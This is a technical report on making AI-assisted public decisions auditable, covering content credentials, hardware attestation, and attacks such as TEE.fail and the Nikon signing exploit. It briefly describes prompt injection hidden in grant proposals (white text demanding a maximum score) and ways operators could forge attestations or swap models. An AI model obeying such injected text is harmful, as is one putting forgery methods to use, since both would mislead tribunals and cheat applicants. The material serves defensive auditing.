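C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends that the manifest for a model's output include additional information, such as the prompt, the time, details of the environment in which the model ran and a link to a signed description of the model. C2PA calls the materials that went into a piece of content its "ingredients".

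For the refusal of 3 March, the agency's server could attach to the recommendation a manifest that identifies version 2.3, links to its signed description and gives hashes of the prompt, the claim form and the two medical reports. When the official finished her letter on 4 March, the agency's software could attach a second manifest to it, listing the recommendation as an ingredient. The tribunal would see which recommendation the letter was supposed to rest on, and an edit to either file in October would cause a hash mismatch. The agency should probably include only hashes of the medical reports, because anyone who received the letter's file could read its manifest.

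Keeping the manifest with the text is harder. Image and video files have room for an embedded manifest, but plain text does not, so C2PA stores the manifest in a separate "sidecar" file, which staff can lose when they move records. If the woman's lawyer copies the reasons into an email, the copy has no manifest. A scan of the paper letter is a new file with a different hash. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva note that taking a screenshot or deliberately removing the metadata also separates the text from its manifest.

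A missing manifest therefore proves little, since the text may still be genuine. Its absence becomes suspicious only if the agency can show that it attached a manifest to every letter from a certain date. C2PA is more useful for the agency's archive than for the letter the woman holds, because the tribunal can compare her letter with the signed original.

A watermark can remain in copied text because it is hidden in the choice of words. In the most common method, the model slightly favours words from a changing "green" list, and a detector later counts them. Paraphrasing weakens the pattern, and a one-word recommendation such as "refuse" is too short to contain one. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva report that attacks have reduced detection of three leading image watermarks to below 50 per cent. Their own test collection contains 12,000 images, audio clips and videos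 but no text, so it provides no error rate for a decision letter.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs in the C2PA format. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators whose pictures have to be trustworthy. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

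Horshack took the picture with a camera that could not sign, then moved the memory card to one that could. He used the second camera's multiple exposure mode, which overlays two frames, and selected the unsigned picture as the first. He took the second frame with the lens cap on, so it added nothing visible. The camera signed the combined image, which passed the check in the online verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack later adapted the method to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

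The camera signed a false account of where the image came from, even though the hash matched the image and the certificate was genuine. He did not have to break the cryptography or steal a key. A benefit agency's server could sign a false record in the same way if a fault, or a member of staff, fed it text that the model had not written.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that later in September, Nikon told users it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued before the suspension, and that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This removed the proof of provenance from genuine photographs as well as fakes. Despite the suspension, cameras that already had a certificate could still sign new images, as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's online service.

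Revocation did not solve the problem either, because the available checking tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack made them check, his fakes failed. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites continued to accept them. Two experts could therefore examine the same signed letter and reach opposite results because of one software setting. A court should ask which tool each expert used, on what date, and whether it checked for revocation.

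If an agency had to revoke the certificate of a server that had signed thousands of letters, it would face Nikon's problem on a larger scale. The accurate letters would fail the same check as the false ones, and the agency would need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Two valid signatures with no proven link

Suppose the contractor keeps the approved 16-gigabyte model in one folder, with its OMS signature intact, while the server loads the 4-gigabyte model from another. The contractor's software writes "version 2.3" and the approved model's hash into the C2PA manifest of every recommendation, then signs the manifest. In November the tribunal's expert checks the signatures on the archived model and the recommendation, and both are valid. The manifest links the two, but that link is only the contractor's assertion. An electronic seal, an organisation's signature with legal effect under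 European Union law, would not prove the link either.

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* shows how this gap can arise without any dishonesty. It explains how to check a model that runs in one of the company's ready-made software packages. The user reads the startup log to find which profile the server selected, looks up the matching model version, and downloads that version and its signature from the catalogue. One example version is called "bf16-tool-calling-fix", after its 16-bit number format and a repair, so the name "Llama 3.1" alone would not identify the right files. The final check examines the new download, and only the startup log, which the operator controls, connects that download to the weights in the server's memory.

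Sharif's draft would narrow the gap by having the server sign each output together with the time, a sequence number, and hashes of the input and the weights. He says no production system yet ties each output to a model version and its training data this way. The sequence numbers could help expose an official who runs a claim three times and keeps one result, since a jump from 847,293 to 847,296 would suggest two missing runs. However, the draft's verification steps do not check for such jumps.

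Sharif also designed the scheme mainly for customers who check an output as soon as it arrives. He recommends accepting a signature only within 300 seconds of its timestamp, replacing the signing keys at least monthly, and removing each old key from public view after a further 30 days. By November the tribunal would have to get the key used on 3 March from the provider's archive and ignore the 300-second limit.

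The server's software would still supply the hash of the weights in each signed output, and a dishonest contractor could change that software to insert a false hash. Sharif's draft allows for a hardware attestation, which could provide evidence from outside the contractor's control if it covered the weights and the signing key never left the protected processor.

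## An attested grant evaluation: binding a model to one output in secure hardware

A contractor that controls the serving software can attach the approved model's hash to another model's output. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this when a public agency uses a language model to help score research proposals. The model, the software that hashes its output and the key that signs the result would all be inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the operator cannot access. The paper describes a design but reports no deployment or measurements, and it advises agencies to measure the overhead on their own systems.

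Funding agencies have a reason to keep the scoring rubric and the model secret, because applicants who knew them could write for the rubric instead of proposing better research. But with both secret, an unsuccessful applicant cannot tell whether the agency used the model and rubric it declared. In Bicakci's design, an appeal board could check this by comparing hashes, without reading the rubric or receiving the weights. The model's output is only advisory, and a panel of human reviewers makes the decision.

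### One proposal, from upload to log

Suppose a marine biologist uploads a 15-page PDF. The agency's intake software hashes the file exactly as it arrived. It then extracts the readable text and the section structure, discards everything else (such as metadata, comments and hidden layers) and hashes the cleaned text. It records both hashes in a log.

The cleaning defends against prompt injection, in which an applicant hides instructions to the model in the document, such as a line of white text telling it to award the maximum score. The software searches for phrases that read like instructions, removes invisible characters, flags suspicious metadata and lists what it found in a sanitisation report. Bicakci accepts that new ways of hiding instructions will get past fixed rules. The rules could also raise false alarms, for example over an honest proposal to study prompt injection.

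When the TEE starts, the processor hashes the serving software, the weights, the rubric, the prompt template and the security settings in a chain, so changing any of them changes the final measurement. The processor signs the measurement with the time and a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just supplied. The operator cannot reuse an old attestation because it would contain the wrong nonce. The verifier, which should be independent of the agency, compares the measurement with a manifest of approved hashes. The agency signed this manifest and entered it in a transparency log when it adopted its evaluation policy.

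Inside the TEE, the software checks the cleaned text against the logged hash, joins it to the prompt and the rubric, and hashes the complete input. The model returns a score for each part of the rubric, its reasons, an uncertainty estimate, and points for the reviewers to examine. The software then hashes this output, gets a timestamp from an outside service and signs the whole package before anything leaves the TEE. It creates a new signing key for each session, and the attestation certifies that key, so a valid signature links the package to the particular launch that the processor measured.

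Bicakci calls the result an attested evaluation bundle. It contains eight items and a signature over all of them:

- the hash of the original file
- the hash of the cleaned text
- the hash of the complete input
- the hash of the output
- the measurement
- the processor's signed attestation
- the timestamp
- the output itself

The agency stores the bundle in an append-only log. If the biologist appeals, the board's expert needs the bundle, the published manifest, the processor maker's certificates and the original PDF. She makes five checks:

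1. The attestation has a valid signature that leads back to the processor's maker.
2. The measurement matches the manifest.
3. The output matches its hash.
4. The hash of the original file matches the PDF in the agency's submission system.
5. The timestamp comes from a trusted service and is earlier than the dispute.

None of these checks uses the hash of the cleaned text or of the complete input. They show the expert that the bundle refers to the right PDF, but not that the model received everything in it. To establish that, she would have to run the same cleaning software on the PDF, rebuild the input from the secret prompt and rubric, and compare both hashes. The board would therefore need confidential access to the rubric after all.

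The bundle also has no field for the sampling temperature or the random seed. Unless the agency fixes them in the measured configuration or keeps them elsewhere, the expert cannot repeat the run. The bundle's formal definition also omits the sanitisation report, although Bicakci writes elsewhere in the paper that the bundle includes it.

### Attesting the processor and the GPU together

On the main processor, the agency would run its software in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the host machine cannot read. With Intel's version, TDX, the hardware measures the software image when the virtual machine is created. A separate protected program then signs the measurement, producing a statement called a quote. The quote includes a field where the agency's software can place its own data, such as a hash. The graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model needs a separate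 attestation.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent steps for an NVIDIA GPU. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns the nonce with a report on its firmware and configuration, signed with a key that it derives at start-up. The verifier checks that the key's certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA has not revoked them, then compares the reported measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values.

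Two valid reports would prove little if they could come from unconnected machines, so the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret session key and encrypt the traffic between them. In the system described in *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), the evidence includes the GPU's report, and the quote also covers the set-up of the encrypted channel. A verifier can then treat the processor and the GPU as one system.

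Evidence about the weights has to come from the software in the virtual machine, because the GPU's report does not identify the model. A GPU running a compressed or retrained model would produce the same report as one running the approved model.

### Weights that load after the measurement

The launch measurement covers only what is in the virtual machine when it starts. Because weights files are large, an operator may prefer to leave them out of the software image and have the software fetch them after launch. The launch measurement is then the same whichever weights the software fetches. Bicakci allows the processor to measure either the weights themselves or a "verifiable pointer" to a sealed copy, but does not explain how the pointer would work.

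The *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure* design puts the expected hashes in the measured software, which then loads only matching files. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' design, the software instead hashes whatever it has loaded and reports the result, so a verifier can decide whether it loaded the right weights.

For a single answer, the software hashes the prompt, the weights, the tokenizer and the answer, and puts the hashes into the attestation quote's data field. If q is the prompt, T the tokenizer, M the model and r the answer, the quote supports the claim that r = M(T(q)). The software computes the hashes only after the data is in protected memory, because the operator controls the disk and could otherwise supply one file for hashing and a different one for loading.

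Chantasantitam and colleagues call this property attestation because it supports claims about an operation, such as how the system produced an answer, as well as about a machine's state. The same method can cover fine-tuning and quantization, the compression by rounding that defeated the signed manifest of the 16-gigabyte model. The software would hash the model before and after compression, so a tribunal's expert could trace the evidence from the approved weights to the compressed ones and then to the answer.

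The method can also be used in an appeal months later. In ordinary attestation, the verifier sends a challenge and waits for the reply, which a tribunal cannot do because it has no part in the original run. With this method, whoever requests the run collects the evidence and can pass it to a verifier afterwards. But the requester also supplies the challenge, so if the agency is the requester, the challenge does not prove to the tribunal when the run took place. The agency would still need an outside timestamp.

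Chantasantitam and colleagues checked a formal model of their protocol with an automated prover. The proof assumes that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works correctly, and it excludes side-channel leaks and physical attacks such as tapping the memory bus. These exclusions matter when the suspect is the operator and keeps the server in its own building, because an operator who extracted the hardware's signing key through such an attack could forge the attestation. The definition of a single answer also omits the sampling settings, though a developer could add them to the measured data.

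The agency's own staff may still be able to get inside an attested virtual machine. Many data centres manage their programs with software called Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that its administrator can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine with full privileges. The administrator could presumably then alter the output before it is signed, without changing the launch measurement. In Schambach and colleagues' system, a component inside the virtual machine also measures the individual application, which receives its decryption keys only if that measurement matches the policy. An administrator who gets into the virtual machine therefore does not get the keys.

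### What the protection costs

Hashing the weights takes longer than producing a short answer. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights in 15 gigabytes of files, on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in protected mode. Measurement and attestation raised the time for one prompt from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, and hashing accounted for 27 seconds of the increase. In a session of 50 prompts, where the software did not rehash the weights for each prompt, the total time rose by about 13 per cent, from 227 to 256 seconds.

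A grants agency should not put all its proposals through one chat session, because each proposal would become part of the input for the next. It could instead hash the weights once and then score each proposal separately, though the researchers did not time this arrangement. At the rate they measured, hashing a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would take about four minutes. An agency could accept that delay once a day, but probably not for every claim.

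Protected mode itself also reduces performance, which two groups measured in 2026 by running the same models with and without it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the B200, a newer GPU than the H100. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in the result. Schambach and colleagues used the H200. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

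| Hardware and software | Model | Conditions | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 | Same | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1,024 in, 256 out, 32 at once | 14.4% |
| One B200, patched | Qwen2.5-72B, compressed | 1,024 in, 256 out, up to 32 at once | Under 1% |
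| One B200, standard | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 at once | 34–39% |
| One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, 8-bit weights | 128 in, 128 out, batches of 1 to 64 | 63% falling to 35% |

Most of the difference comes from communication, since protected mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. On the B200, each instruction that the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. Standard serving software also waits for each new token to come back before starting the next step, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid applied patches that removed the wait. GPUs that share a model also have to encrypt the traffic between them, which no patch avoids.

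Public agencies may not see the smallest slowdowns, because their tasks often combine a long document with a short answer. In a separate test with 256 tokens of output, MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs lost 9.0 per cent of its speed when the input was about 4,000 tokens and 14.5 per cent when it was about 32,000. A model with 397 billion weights, divided among eight GPUs in a way that needed less traffic between them, lost only 1.9 per cent with the longer input.

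Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine took. Schambach and colleagues found that attesting the processor and the GPU took 1.2 seconds on average, but they ran the verifier on the same computer to avoid network delays. They also had to skip some checks because their machine was a pre-production model.

These overheads would probably be manageable for an agency that scores a few thousand proposals a year. A contractor that runs models at large scale might want to switch off protected mode to recover a third of its capacity, but it could not then produce a valid GPU attestation.

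### What vendors sell today

Model Vault Encrypted, from the AI company Cohere, is the documented product closest to Bicakci's design. It was in beta in August 2026, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that a program on the customer's own computers checks combined evidence from the processor and the GPU before it sends anything, then encrypts the prompt with a key bound to the attested machine. Cohere publishes the approved measurements in signed releases and says it keeps the code open so outsiders can rebuild the software and compare the results. It also says any change to the model alters the measurements.

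Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* adds that customers who use its Python package receive an attestation certificate with every response. Cohere suggests keeping these certificates as a record of the environment that served each request. The fields listed in Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* cover the processor, the GPU, the firmware, the software and the policy that approved them, but do not include a hash of the prompt or the answer. An agency could therefore file a genuine certificate from 3 March with an answer that somebody had rewritten, or with the answer to another person's claim.

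The certificate's value to a tribunal also depends on the processor. On Intel machines, Intel's attestation service signs the result, and an outside expert can check the signature against Intel's public keys. On AMD machines, the customer's program makes the assessment and signs it with its own temporary key. Cohere describes this as a record of the program's appraisal, not a third-party credential. If the agency is the customer, the tribunal would be relying on the agency's own evidence.

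Cohere designed the product to protect customers from Cohere and the cloud provider, but a rejected claimant is more likely to suspect the customer, which here is the agency. Cohere says it keeps no prompts or responses. This is good for the claimant's privacy, but it means Cohere cannot give the tribunal a second copy to compare with the agency's.

Other vendors' services have similar aims. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine, with a publicly verifiable policy listing the approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt. Alibaba Cloud lets customers upload an encrypted model, which its platform decrypts only after checking the environment. This controls where the weights can run, but the steps Alibaba describes do not produce a signed record of each answer. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024,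 handles requests from Apple's own devices and is designed to keep no user data afterwards. Bicakci also cites a 2025 technical report from Anthropic on the design principles and security risks of confidential inference.

As described, none of these services gives an outsider a signed record linking a particular prompt and answer to attested weights.

### A proposed receipt for each answer

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a standard format for such a record. Software in a TEE would sign one receipt for each answer. The receipt would contain the measurements of the environment, the time, a sequence number, and hashes of the model, the request, the response and the attestation document. The tribunal's expert could compare the request and response hashes for the refusal of 3 March with the agency's file.

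The proposal has no official standing. Like Sharif's, it is an individual draft submitted to the internet's standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF labels it "Work in Progress", and it expires on 6 January 2027 unless it is renewed. According to a disclosure filed with the IETF, a pending patent application may cover parts of the draft, and anyone who implements it is offered a free licence. A contract could still require a vendor to issue these receipts, but a court should not treat compliance with the draft as compliance with a standard.

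Tsyrulnikov notes that the model hash in a receipt does not by itself show that the software loaded those weights. An expert would also have to examine the attested software and how it loads models. The first version covers only the main processor and forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in protected mode, so an agency running a large model would need separate GPU evidence. Sampling settings are listed as a possible addition.

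The receipt contains only a hash of the attestation document, so the agency would have to keep the document as well. Bicakci's bundle includes the attestation itself. In either case, the expert in November would also need the processor maker's certificates and the manifest that applied in March.

*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a simpler receipt in which the issuer signs an outcome together with a hash of the request. Anyone could use the issuer's published key to check offline what it had signed. But like the contractor's signature on a C2PA manifest, the issuer's signature alone would not show which weights produced the outcome.

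### Who approves the reference values

In Bicakci's design, the expert compares the measurement with a manifest that the agency wrote. If the agency approved a rubric that unfairly penalised small universities, or weights that a contractor had tampered with, the measurement would still match. The public log stops the agency from secretly changing the manifest after a complaint, but nobody can tell from a hash what the rubric contains. The agency could even approve two rubrics and choose between them for each applicant. Both would match the log unless the manifest stated which rubric applied to which competition.

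Bicakci acknowledges this conflict of interest. He would prefer an independent body to hold the manifest, such as a regulator, a standards organisation or a consortium, but leaves the arrangements to others. The difficulty varies from one part of the system to another:

| Part of the system | Likely source of the approved hash | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and GPU firmware | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | The maker's signature |
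| Serving software | The vendor or the agency | A rebuild from the source code, if it is public |
| Weights | The model's developer or the agency | The developer's signature, if there is one |
| Rubric and prompt template | The agency | Nothing, without access to the text |

An independent custodian would be most useful for the rubric and the prompt. It could receive both in confidence before a competition opened, compute and publish their hashes, and keep a copy of the text. In an appeal, it could give that copy to the board's expert under a confidentiality order. The expert could then read the rubric in force at the time without relying on the agency to produce the right version.

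The custodian would also have to work quickly. Each security update to the serving software changes the measurement, and the server would fail verification until the custodian approved the new value. If approval took a month, the agency would have to choose between running software with a known flaw and suspending its evaluations. It might ask to approve its own updates, which would restore the conflict of interest. The custodian would also have to keep the old values, since an appeal in November may concern software that the agency replaced in April.

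### Cleaning outside the protected area

The intake software that cleans the proposals runs outside the TEE, so the measurement does not cover it. If a fault dropped the last five pages of the biologist's proposal, the log would hold correct hashes of the full PDF and of the remaining ten pages of text, and all five checks would pass. A dishonest employee could remove the pages with the same result.

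Bicakci argues that nobody could silently omit content without breaking the hash function or compromising the logging system. But the agency runs that system, so this offers little protection against the agency. An expert could discover an omission by cleaning the original PDF again, but only if the agency had kept the exact version of the software.

Even when the software works as intended, it can remove material the applicant wanted reviewers to see. The design keeps only readable text and section structure, so the biologist's maps and graphs would not reach the model. In a disability claim, the medical reports may be scanned pages. The intake software would have to convert these to text before computing the hash, and it might misread a date or a dose.

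Moving the cleaning into the TEE would bring it under the measurement, but software that reads PDFs is complicated and often has security flaws, so the agency would be opening files from strangers in the same TEE as its secret rubric. The cleaning could instead run in its own TEE, but the expert would then have to connect two attestations, and Bicakci lists linking attestations across several stages as an unsolved problem. A simpler precaution would be to send the biologist the cleaned text when she applies, so that she could point out the missing pages before the panel met and keep a copy outside the agency's control.

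### What the panel does with the output

The log is also outside the TEE, so an official could still run a proposal several times and keep only one bundle. Sequence numbers might expose the missing bundles, as long as restarting the TEE did not reset the count. The custodian could also issue a single-use code for each proposal, and the TEE would require that code before running the model. A second run would then need a second code, and the custodian would have a record of it.

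In Bicakci's design, the panel records its funding decision separately from the model's output, so that the bundle is evidence of the model's advice and never authorises a grant. But the bundle would be the same whether the reviewers studied the advice, ignored it or copied the scores without opening the proposal. Bicakci asks reviewers to log their disagreements with the model, but an empty log could mean that they considered the scores carefully and agreed, or that they didn't consider them at all.

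Reviewers who read the output and then disregard it may still have to disclose it. In the TRAX case, the court held that the administrative record includes the AI reports that the decision-makers considered, even if they did not rely on them. If the Army's software had produced signed, timestamped bundles and the Army had handed them over, TRAX could have shown more easily when the analyst ran the reports and what they contained. TRAX would still have needed the evaluators' drafts, emails or testimony to show that the reports affected the evaluation.

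## Forged hardware attestations: the TEE.fail findings

Bicakci's grant-evaluation design depends on the operator being unable to extract signing keys from the protected hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys. A contractor with one of these keys could produce a valid attestation for the approved model while running a cheaper one.

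### What the researchers achieved

An attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A contractor that owns its servers has both. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attack would fit into a maintenance visit, since it takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security and about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

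On Intel servers, the researchers recovered attestation keys from machines with the status "UpToDate", so keeping a server fully updated does not prevent the attack. They could then sign attestations for software that had never run in a TEE. According to *Physical integrity*, one of their forgeries contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. A contractor could just as easily insert the hash of version 2.3. Supplying a fresh nonce would not expose the forgery, because the holder of the key can sign the nonce too.

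The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running a language-model front end with no TEE protection, by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. In the design that Chantasantitam and colleagues describe, the processor's signed quote connects the processor to the GPU, so a forged quote can make an unconnected GPU look like part of the same system.

On AMD servers, the TEE.fail researchers took a signing key from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine. An operator who stole the session key in Bicakci's design could keep the genuine attestation and sign a recommendation the model never gave.

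Researchers published two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, a few weeks before TEE.fail. Intel acknowledges that both could expose the attestation keys of SGX, its older kind of TEE, on servers with the previous generation of memory. TEE.fail extended the threat to Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6.

These demonstrations show that forgery is affordable, but they don't show how often it happens. One of the targets was a non-production copy of a service that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions.

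### Whether "out of scope" is an adequate answer

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the findings do not change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) says that commercial TEEs generally treat active hardware tampering as out of scope. A system that joins an NVIDIA GPU to an Intel or AMD processor is subject to the processor's exclusion of these attacks, whatever protection the GPU has by itself.

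Intel also declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap and Battering RAM. An expert who checked a server only against that catalogue could miss both attacks.

The vendors' answer makes sense for a bank that rents machines from a cloud provider it already trusts to keep them physically secure. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs were meant for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, but that many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. A benefit claimant who suspects the agency or its contractor also needs a proof that doesn't depend on trusting the operator.

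AMD defends customers against a dishonest operator who attacks through software. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* announces fixes for a flaw that a malicious hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, could have exploited. The company's threat model does not cover an operator who opens the server's case to attack the hardware. AMD has made at least one exception, releasing fixes in December 2025 for another attack that required physical access, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as outside the threat model too.

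Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to understand how the machine that produced it is physically protected. For a tribunal, this means asking who could enter the room, who had administrator rights and who repaired the server. Courts are used to such questions, but they must answer them from access logs and witnesses, the kind of evidence that attestation was supposed to make less important.

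### The server room, the contractor and the cloud

An agency employee with a key card to the server room and an administrator account meets both conditions for the attack. If the claimant accuses the agency of deliberate deception, an attestation from that room is little stronger as evidence than the agency's word. It is still useful against accidents, such as a technician loading version 2.4 by mistake, and against an intruder who breaks in over the internet and never touches the hardware.

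A contractor has a financial motive as well as access. If using a smaller model saved one cent per claim, the contractor would recover the cost of $1,000 of equipment after 100,000 claims, though it would also need someone able and willing to carry out the attack. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a design for checking proprietary software, recommends that no party with a reason to cheat should have physical access to the attested machine. It favours a neutral host and names large cloud providers as natural candidates, because they control entry tightly and often keep their data centres' locations secret.

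Rezabek and colleagues argue for trusting large cloud providers because one caught attacking its customers' machines would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain. *Physical integrity* adds that an attacker would have to get equipment past guards and biometric checks, which would involve several people who might talk.

But a cloud provider is not neutral in every dispute, because a government may be one of its largest customers and may also have legal power over it. *Physical integrity* points to national security letters, US government demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. These letters compel disclosure, so they threaten the secrecy of a grant agency's rubric more than the accuracy of its records. But the essay also argues that Google could get into a customer's TEE through the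 firmware that starts it, because Google publishes that firmware without its source code.

One reader of the essay asked whether its advice was just to trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has physical access to the machine and that a large cloud provider prevents such access, but conceded that legal compulsion remains a problem. On this view, a tribunal that accepts attestation from a cloud is trusting both the chip maker and the cloud provider. That may be reasonable when the suspect is a contractor renting the machine, but is less reassuring when it is a national government.

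A contractor could also falsely claim to be using a cloud. Rezabek and colleagues stress that ordinary attestation contains no evidence of where the processor is. *Physical integrity* describes how Google's published firmware could run "in my basement lab" and get an Intel attestation that looked just like one from Google's data centre.

### Checking a 2026 attestation in 2029

Suppose the agency refused the disability claim on 3 March 2026 and an auditor's expert examines the attestation in 2029. A later theft of the key does not affect the mathematical check, so the signature will still verify. But anyone with the stolen key could also have made that signature at any time after the theft.

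An outside timestamp helps with the second point. Someone who steals a key in 2028 can write any date in a forged attestation, but cannot get an honest timestamping service to have stamped it two years earlier. The expert's conclusion depends on what she learns about the server's key:

| What the expert learns | With an outside timestamp from March 2026 | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the key in 2028 | That theft cannot explain the attestation | The attestation may be a forgery from 2028 |
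| Someone stole the key in January 2026 | Forgery is possible | Forgery is possible |
| Someone stole the key, date unknown | Forgery is possible only if the theft came before the timestamp | Forgery is possible whatever the date of the theft |
| No known theft, but the processor model is vulnerable | She must ask who could reach the server up to March 2026 | She must ask who could reach it up to 2029 |

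The timestamp cannot show that the attestation predates the attack, because the researchers published TEE.fail about four months before the refusal. A timestamp on a record from 2024 could at least show that the method was not yet public at the time.

The timestamp also has to cover the attestation and the final signature. In Bicakci's design, the software gets its timestamp before it signs the bundle, so a thief who later obtained the keys could attach a new attestation and signature to an old, timestamped output. The agency can prevent this by getting a second timestamp on the finished bundle the same day.

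Revocation records show when someone withdrew trust in a key, which may be long after the key was stolen. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that revocation through the chip maker has to wait until someone reports the problem and the maker acts, and suggests that the machine's owner should be able to withdraw its own endorsement sooner. An expert should therefore treat the revocation date as the latest likely date of compromise. The absence of a revocation is only weak evidence that a key is safe, because a theft may have gone unnoticed.

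Flaws that makers can patch are easier to check for afterwards. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process in which Intel adds the latest signed components to the trusted set and everyone concerned installs them. If the agency kept Intel's list of current versions from March 2026, the expert can check whether the server had the fixes available then. For the physical attack that AMD patched, the advisory lists a "platform info bit", a marker that should let her tell from a stored report whether a server had the fix. TEE.fail has no fix, so no such marker can distinguish a safe server from a vulnerable one.

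She should also expect new flaws to have appeared by 2029. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk lists attacks on Intel or AMD TEEs in 2023, 2024 and 2025. If researchers disclose another flaw in 2027, a server that was fully updated in March 2026 will have been vulnerable at the time. Its attestations could still be true, so the expert would have to consider whether anyone with access was likely to have known about the flaw a year before its publication.

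Checking software may reject old evidence merely because certificates have expired. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft standard by three Intel engineers (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), describes one way to avoid this for signed statements of who owns a server. The checking software takes a date from the user and accepts the statement only if that date falls within the validity periods of both the statement and the signer's certificates. The expert could enter 3 March 2026 and cite the outside timestamp as her reason.

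The agency should save the attestation, the maker's certificates, the revocation lists and version lists current on the day, and any statement of ownership, and have an outside party timestamp them all. If it keeps only the attestation, the expert will need Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to supply the rest, and they may no longer be able to.

### Evidence of who holds the machine

Each processor has a unique identifier, which an outsider can find in the attestation or in the maker's certificates. If the cloud provider signs a list of the identifiers in its data centres, a verifier can reject an attestation from any other machine. Sakurai explains that this works even against an attacker who has extracted a key from his own server, because the maker's certificate ties that key to that server's identifier. Several schemes use this idea or something close to it:

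| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD only, and apparently closed to ordinary organisations |
| Intel's POE | The owner, or someone who signs on the owner's behalf | Intel only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | A prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip or a virtual version of one | A prototype, tested on Intel |
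| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, through human witnesses | Someone has to verify each processor |

Sakurai's check added only about 5 milliseconds to verification. Sakurai reports that the separate security chip in Data Center Execution Assurance, a design by Rezabek and colleagues, takes about 550 milliseconds to produce its evidence.

None of these schemes protects against an organisation that attacks a machine it has vouched for, and Sakurai expressly excludes that case. If the agency signs a statement that it owns the server, it confirms what worries the claimant. Bronk and colleagues' draft allows the signer to be a different body from the owner, so an audit office could inspect the server room, record the processor's identifier and sign the statement. This would resemble the Alliance's use of witnesses. But Intel's software makes these statements valid for five years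 by default, and the agency could move or sell the server in that time. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods for this reason.

Inspections also have to begin before the first claim and continue without gaps. Once an attacker has the key, he no longer needs the equipment, so an inspector who finds nothing inside the server in November cannot rule out an attack the previous February. Seals and cameras would help cover the time between visits. A second-hand server might arrive with its key already stolen. Sakurai suggests resetting the machine's identity at installation. According to *Physical integrity*, forgeries under the old identity then fail against current endorsements. An agency that resets a server later should keep the old endorsements, because its earlier decisions depend on them.

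### Several operators and new hardware

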